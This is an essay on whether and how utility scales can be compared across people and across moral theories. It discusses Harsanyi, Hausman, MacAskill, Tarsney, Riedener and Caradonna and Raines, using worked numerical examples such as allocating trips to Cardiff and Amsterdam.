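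But this rule counts credence twice. Suppose A and B have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and each values its own best outcome at 1 and the other's at 0. The random dictator point is worth 0.9 on A's scale and 0.1 on B's, so it falls 0.1 short of A's best outcome and 0.9 short of B's. Rescaling therefore makes each of A's points count nine times as much as each of B's. Multiplying by the credences adds another factor of nine, so A ends up with 81 times B's influence. Armstrong mentions some obvious repairs but says they all have continuity problems, meaning that a small change in the inputs can make the result jump. The rule also relies on a shared default, because it measures from the random dictator point.

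## Is any way of matching scales more than a convention?

Every rule for matching scales treats some step on one party's scale as equal to some step on another's, such as the step from the worst outcome to the best. People who apply such a rule might be making a factual claim, which could be false, that both parties gain the same amount from these steps. Or they might mean that counting the steps equally is fair to the parties when nobody knows whose gain is larger.

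### Facts and fairness

Suppose a club has two free trips to give away, one to Cardiff and one to Amsterdam, and Ann and Bob both want Cardiff. Few things please or upset Ann much, and she would hardly mind getting Amsterdam. Bob cares greatly about almost everything and has dreamed of Cardiff for years. They could still make the same choices among lotteries. The zero-one rule, the variance rule and similar rules would then give them the same scale, so by those rules it would make no difference who went to Cardiff.

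This is factually wrong, since Bob gains more from Cardiff than Ann does, but it may be right as a fair procedure. A club secretary who knows only how Ann and Bob choose has a good reason to toss a coin. Once the secretary learns how much Bob cares, tossing a coin requires a different justification. Perhaps members would exaggerate their feelings if it helped them, or perhaps strong feelings shouldn't earn anyone a better trip. These may be good reasons to ignore the difference between the two gains, even though Bob's is still larger.

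Some economists would reject the example because it assumes there is a fact about who cares more. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the narrower point that people's choices are not enough to compare the strength of their preferences. This is correct for lotteries, but Jevons's conclusion doesn't follow from it, because we have other evidence about people. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, suggests that two people suffer about equally if they undergo the same painful medical procedure, protest equally loudly and have similar brain activity.

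### Imagining a change of places

Harsanyi proposed that we compare people's gains by imagining ourselves in their places. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain his argument using an observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone affected by a decision. One prospect is morally better than another if the observer would prefer it. The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The observer is also sympathetic, which means that when imagining being Ann, with her tastes and character, the observer ranks prospects exactly as Ann does.

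The observer has preferences about outcomes such as "being Ann in Cardiff" and "being Bob in Amsterdam", and a single utility function represents them all. Suppose it gives these numbers:

| | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ann | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Being Bob | 10 | 90 | 80 |

If Ann goes to Cardiff and Bob to Amsterdam, the observer has an even chance of 50 or 10, which is worth 30. If they swap trips, the observer has an even chance of 40 or 90, which is worth 65. Bob should therefore go to Cardiff. Ann and Bob each have their own scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 100 for Cardiff. The observer shrinks Ann's to a length of 10 and Bob's to a length of 80, so each of Bob's points counts eight times as much as each of Ann's. The offsets cancel when the observer compares options, so the observer maximises a weighted sum.

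The weights come entirely from the observer's preferences about whom to be. Sympathy requires the observer to agree with Ann about Ann's outcomes and with Bob about Bob's, but it doesn't determine how the two sets compare. Another observer, just as rational and sympathetic, could swap the two rows of the table and send Ann to Cardiff. The thought experiment would reveal a fact about who gains more only if we had grounds for saying that one of these observers is mistaken.

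In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) argues that preferences can't supply such grounds. A bystander's actual preferences have no bearing on whether Ann or Bob is better off. Someone might prefer to be Ann because she is nobler rather than better off. Someone else might prefer to be Bob because he is better off, but then the judgement that he is better off explains the preference and can't be based on it. Psychological laws may explain how upbringing and circumstances produce preferences, but they don't show how well the world satisfies one person's preferences compared with another's.

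Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi answered doubts about whether such comparisons state facts by comparing them to probabilities. A rational gambler has to act as if she had assigned a probability to every event, even when she has little evidence. Someone who makes consistent and impartial choices for others must likewise act as if she had compared their gains. This is a good argument that we can't avoid using some rate of exchange, but it doesn't show which rate is correct. Two secretaries could both follow Harsanyi's conditions consistently, with one acting as if Bob's gain were eight times Ann's and the other as if it were one eighth of hers.

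### What preferences alone can support

Hausman argues mainly against the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world satisfies that person's preferences. On this view, we compare Ann's welfare with Bob's by comparing how high each stands in their own ranking of outcomes. With only a ranking, we can say that someone is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between, but we can't compare two people who are both in between. Counting the outcomes above and below each person wouldn't help, since the count depends on how finely we divide outcomes, and there are infinitely many lotteries on either side.

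Utilities based on lotteries allow more comparisons, provided that each person's scale has a top and a bottom. Hausman argues, without the usual appeal to fairness, that the zero-one rule is then the only correct way to compare people, if it covers everything a person has ever conceived, not just the options at hand. If Ann and Bob are both at the bottom of their rankings, the world satisfies none of their preferences, so neither can have less preference satisfaction than the other. Anyone who says that Bob is worse off must be measuring something else, such as his feelings.

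But the rule has results that few people would accept. Under it, being able to imagine greater bliss makes someone worse off, because it raises the top of their scale and leaves them further below it. Ann and Bob gain equally from Cardiff if it is the best thing either can conceive and Amsterdam is the worst. One reader, responding to a summary that Hausman called an accurate account of the paper, objected that improving a bacterium's state from worst to best would count as much as doing the same for a human. Hausman thinks such results give us reason to reject the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

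In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to Hausman, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. Weintraub also doubts that we should reject an account of welfare because it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, since that test could undermine other plausible accounts too. Accounts based on pleasure, for example, might fail it, since Skyrms and Narens found no common unit for different people's pleasures. Even if Hausman is wrong about the zero-one rule, his argument makes it hard to see how preferences alone could show that Bob gains more than Ann.

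Utility may not even measure how one person's gains compare with each other. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility reflects both a person's welfare and their attitude to taking risks with it. Suppose Ann and Bob are both indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bob may be neutral about risk and find Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in welfare. Ann may find it only halfway but dislike risk enough to be indifferent too. Even if Cardiff gave both the same welfare gain over Amsterdam, its gain over Bangkok would be twice as large for Ann as for Bob. On utility scales running from 0 for Amsterdam to 100 for Cardiff, that gain would be 25 for both.

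Dietrich tries to separate welfare from attitude to risk by assuming that a person's attitude to risks with their welfare is the same at every level of welfare. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4 for certain. Preferences among lotteries then leave three numbers in a person's welfare scale undetermined instead of two: the offset, the unit and the attitude to risk. When Dietrich uses this measure in Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism, the theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Matching the ends of two people's utility scales therefore lets us compare their gains in welfare only if we also know their attitudes to risk.

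### What moral theories share

Hedden allows evidence from nervous systems and protests when comparing people, but this evidence has no obvious counterpart for moral theories. He considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it. If we count a point of total happiness the same as a point of average happiness, the average view again has almost no influence.

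Multiplying the average view's figures by 12 billion would give the two views equal stakes in this decision. But the average view would then have more at stake than the other if the policy raised the population to 23 billion, and less if the new population were 25 billion. Nothing in either theory singles out 24 billion as the population at which the stakes should be equal.

The philosopher Edward Gracely was among the first to raise this problem, and in 1996 he defended following the theory in which one has the most credence. Gustafsson compares moral theories to national currencies. We can exchange pounds for dollars without a world currency, but we need a rate that isn't arbitrary. Markets set that rate for currencies, but nothing similar exists for moral theories. Yet Gustafsson also found that rules which avoid such comparisons can recommend plans that are worse according to every theory.

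Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, replies to the sceptics that some theories have enough in common to compare. Suppose Clara is sure that she should maximise value and that pleasure has value, but isn't sure whether beauty does. Her credence is 0.6 that only pleasure has value and 0.4 that both do. An evening at a comedy club offers 5 units of pleasure. A gallery offers 2 units of pleasure and some beauty, which the second theory considers as valuable as 10 units of pleasure. The gallery's expected value is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6, so Clara should go there. If her credence in the second theory were 0.2, the gallery's expected value would be 4 and she should choose the comedy club.

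Clara gets the rate of exchange from her theories, since both recognise pleasure and the second compares it with beauty. A theory that values several goods can also serve as a bridge between theories that have no goods in common. For example, a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge can connect one that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge. If she has credence in several such bridges, they must imply the same rate.

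All this assumes that a unit of pleasure has the same value whichever theory is true. Tarsney describes a version of the case where this is doubtful. Clara might think that only pleasure matters if value is independent of our attitudes, but that beauty matters too if value depends on what we care about. She would then be unsure about the nature of value, and we'd have no obvious reason to hold the value of pleasure constant. Tarsney concludes that we can compare some theories and perhaps not others, and that the difficult cases are no reason to give up on the easy ones. This is a good reply to the claim that no theories are comparable, but it doesn't help with Hedden's example.

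Agreement on the ratios between gains isn't enough to put two theories on a common scale. Sepielli once proposed that if two theories agree on the ratio between two gains, we can treat the gains themselves as equal across the theories. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, tests this on utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. On both theories, treating Betty does as much good as treating Annie. Each gain is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so 9 utilitarian points would match 1 prioritarian point. If the two people are 64 instead, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the rate is about 17 to 1. Since the two rates conflict, the proposal contradicts itself, and Sepielli has withdrawn it.

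Comparison is also easier for someone who works out the competing views herself. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) gives the example of Inti, who wants to eat fish but has conflicting intuitions about animals. She first assumes that their suffering is negligible, and scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Going without the fish would disappoint her equally under this assumption, so avoiding it stays at −1, but eating it falls to −6. With equal credence in the two assumptions, eating scores −2.5 and avoiding scores −1, so she should avoid the fish. Inti can compare the two views because she held the badness of her disappointment fixed. Someone torn between what Peter Singer wrote and what W. D. Ross wrote can't be sure that both used the same unit.

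### A common scale of value

In his 2014 thesis, MacAskill argues that comparisons between theories can be true even when we have no formula for finding them. People say things like "if Singer is right, my duties to the global poor are much stronger than I had thought", and seem to mean something by it. He also gives a moral counterpart of the person who cares little: Meursault, who reads more and more nihilist literature and stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, and finally of his own happiness.

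Suppose these three things each make up a third of what Meursault values at first. If we rescale his moral view to the same range at every stage, his own happiness takes up a third of the range, then half, then all of it. It seems to become more important to him each time he stops valuing something else, until it suddenly has no value. It would be more natural to say that its value stayed the same until he stopped believing in it, while the total value he believed in shrank. Rules that equalise the range or the variance can't describe this change, so MacAskill rejects them as accounts of the facts.

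Another of his examples shows why common content may not be enough to fix a rate. Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters, but that her friends' welfare matters more. Suppose a point of welfare counts as 10 for a friend and 1 for a stranger. She then decides that everyone counts equally. She may have concluded that friendship adds no moral value, so that everyone counts as 1, or that she should regard everyone as she regards her friends, so that everyone counts as 10.

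The two conclusions rank all options the same way, but they can lead to different choices when Sophie is unsure. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in her new view and 0.8 in a theory that forbids her to break a promise, and that breaking it is as bad, under that theory, as losing 1 point on her old scale. If breaking the promise would give a stranger one point of welfare, the expected benefit is 0.2 if everyone counts as 1 and 2 if everyone counts as 10. The expected wrong is 0.8 either way, so she should keep the promise in the first case and break it in the second.

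MacAskill explains the difference with an analogy to mass. Some philosophers think that an object's mass is a property of the object itself, not just a matter of being heavier or lighter than other objects. On this view, a world where everything had twice the mass would be different from ours. MacAskill proposes that options also have definite amounts of choiceworthiness. If saving a life would have twice as much choiceworthiness under one theory as under another, that fact makes the comparison true, and no normalisation is needed.

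A sceptic could accept the analogy and still have no way to find the rate, because we can't put options from two moral theories on a balance as we can with objects. MacAskill distinguishes what makes comparisons true from how we can discover them, and suggests that common content may provide evidence about the common scale. Gustafsson replies to such proposals that we could have a common scale and still not know how to convert each theory's units to it. MacAskill isn't certain that the scale exists. He recommends giving some credence to the possibility that theories are incomparable, and using the variance rule for that part of one's credence.

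### Working back from decisions

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested deriving the rate of exchange from judgements about what someone should do when uncertain. Suppose a diner is choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap, and divides her credence between Singer's theory and a traditional one. If she should order the wrap whenever her credence in Singer's theory is above about 1%, then the choice matters about 100 times as much under Singer's theory. Stefan Riedener developed this approach into a form of constructivism, on which such judgements make the comparisons true rather than reveal comparisons that already exist.

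Riedener's main result is the counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem, with moral theories in place of people. According to Hedden, Riedener proves that if each theory's ranking and our judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty all satisfy certain axioms, we can choose units for the theories so that our judgements maximise expected choiceworthiness. The units come from these judgements, just as they come from the overall ranking in Harsanyi's theorem, so we need the judgements first.

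Hedden objects that he has almost no intuitions about what morally uncertain people should do, except in extreme cases. If we want the theory to provide these judgements, we can't also start from them. MacAskill adds that this approach gets the order of explanation backwards. If we think that someone with a 20% credence in Singer's view of poverty should give money away, it is because we already believe much more is at stake on Singer's view than on the usual one.

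Constructivists can reply that a few judgements may be enough to settle many decisions. Suppose Alice feels sure that she should buy bed nets instead of dinner once her credence in a demanding theory reaches 0.2. Then four times as much must be at stake under the demanding theory as under its rival, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If a second decision matters half as much as the first under the demanding theory and just as much under its rival, its threshold must be 1/3. Alice may find that threshold absurd and revise her first judgement. This method makes her choices consistent, but someone who started from a different threshold could be just as consistent. Constructivists need a further reason to say that only one of them is right.

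### A common measuring stick

For people, Caradonna and Raines give a more precise account of when a common unit is available. They generalise the pound to a "virtual commodity", which can be any operation that we can apply to an option in larger or smaller amounts, provided that applying two units and then three has the same effect as applying five. To measure how much better one option is than another for Ann, we find how many units we must add to the worse option to make it as good for her as the better one.

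An operation can serve as a measuring stick for someone only if more of it is always better for that person, and adding the same amount to two options never changes which one the person prefers. Once we choose such a stick, it determines the person's utility function except for the offset. If the same stick works for everyone, we can express everyone's gains in a common unit.

Sometimes no change in outcome can be used as a common unit for everyone's scale. If two people's interests are completely opposed, as when they divide a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, any change that is better for one is worse for the other. Two moral theories with exactly opposite rankings would have the same problem.

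Even money can fail to provide a common unit. Caradonna and Raines imagine three households with different tastes and two possible taxes that raise the same revenue, each on a different good. We could measure a household's utility by the money it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is. The total loss is then about 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. But no common measuring stick could produce these utilities. A proportional increase in everything a household consumes does work as a common stick for all three. On that measure, the total losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax looks better. This stick counts a 1% loss the same for each household, although one has twice the income of the others, and not everyone would agree that those losses matter equally.

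A common unit lets us compare gains but not levels, which leads to ranking options by the sum of their utilities. Suppose the points for the agreements X = (10, 2), Y = (7, 5) and Z = (3, 10) are already in a common unit. The offsets are still arbitrary, so we can subtract 7 from all of A's utilities and 2 from all of B's. X becomes (3, 0) and Y becomes (0, 3). These are mirror images, so a rule that treats everyone alike must rank X and Y equally. The same argument applies to any two options with the same sum, so X also ties with an option worth (3, 9) on the original scale. Z is better than that option for B and no worse for A, so Z beats X.

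The argument uses the same conditions as d'Aspremont and Gevers's derivation of the sum. Caradonna and Raines show that the result still holds when we consider only sets of utilities with a common unit.

With lotteries, the choice of measuring stick determines which familiar rule we get. Suppose Ann and Bob will travel together, and both rank Cardiff first and Amsterdam last. On scales from 0 for Amsterdam to 100 for Cardiff, Ann puts Bangkok at 75 and Bob now puts it at 25. They can go to Bangkok or enter a draw with a 45% chance of Cardiff and a 55% chance of Amsterdam. The draw is worth 45 to each, so choosing it over Bangkok lowers Ann's utility by 30 and raises Bob's by 20.

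One possible unit is a shift of one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This shift is worth one point to both Ann and Bob, whatever lottery they start with. Adding utilities in this unit means adding zero-one utilities, as relative utilitarianism does. Bangkok then wins because Ann's loss of 30 exceeds Bob's gain of 20.

We could instead use a stick that shrinks a lottery towards the worst prize. For example, we keep 90% of each prize's probability and give the other 10% to Amsterdam. Since Amsterdam is worth 0 to both, this lowers each person's utility by a tenth, and doing it twice leaves 81%. Each shrinking multiplies utility by the same factor, so the number of shrinkings between two utilities depends on their ratio. In symbols, the utility in this unit is

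log[*u*(lottery) − *u*(worst prize)]

A positive amount on this measure reverses the shrinking and moves the lottery away from the worst prize. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the Nash product, with the worst prize as the default. If the choice changes from Bangkok to the draw, Ann loses about 4.8 shrinkings (from 75 to 45) and Bob gains about 5.6 (from 25 to 45), so the draw has the higher total.

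Other shifts of probability work as well, provided that they are good for both people.

| What counts as one unit | Ann's loss from choosing the draw | Bob's gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 1% from Amsterdam to Cardiff | 30 | 20 | Bangkok |
| Moving 1% from Amsterdam to Bangkok | 40 | 80 | Draw |
| Moving 1% from Bangkok to Cardiff | 120 | 27 | Bangkok |
| Reversing one 10% shrinking towards Amsterdam | 4.8 | 5.6 | Draw |

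The first three rows all add ordinary expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but with different weights. According to Caradonna and Raines, we can choose the weights in that theorem because we can choose which probabilities to shift.

They also prove that if a group's preferences are varied enough, every way of matching scales is a shift of this kind, a stretching or shrinking, or a combination of both. This rules out many other ways of transforming utilities before adding them, such as squaring. Some of the combinations amount to a Nash product that measures gains from a point below the worst prize. The theorem therefore gives some support to adding expected utilities and to adding their logarithms, both of which critics had called arbitrary.

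The derivations of relative utilitarianism and the Nash product apply to a limited set of cases, because they assume that the prizes are sums of money and that everyone prefers more to less. Shifting probability from the worst prize to the best requires everyone to agree on which prizes are worst and best, and shrinking towards the worst prize requires them to agree on the worst. Moral theories that disagree about whether extinction is worse than survival don't meet this condition.

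Even where everyone agrees, the theorem doesn't determine which row of the table to use. Each measuring stick meets the same two conditions, and a planner who uses any one of them consistently will satisfy Arrow's other requirements. To prefer the first row, we would have to say that the whole step from Amsterdam to Cardiff matters equally to Ann and Bob, while preferring the last would require saying that losing a tenth of one's distance from Amsterdam matters equally to both. Nothing in their preferences supports one claim over the other, and both could be false if Ann cares little about where she goes and Bob cares a lot. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel, and they say that choosing among the possible units requires further economic or moral reasons.
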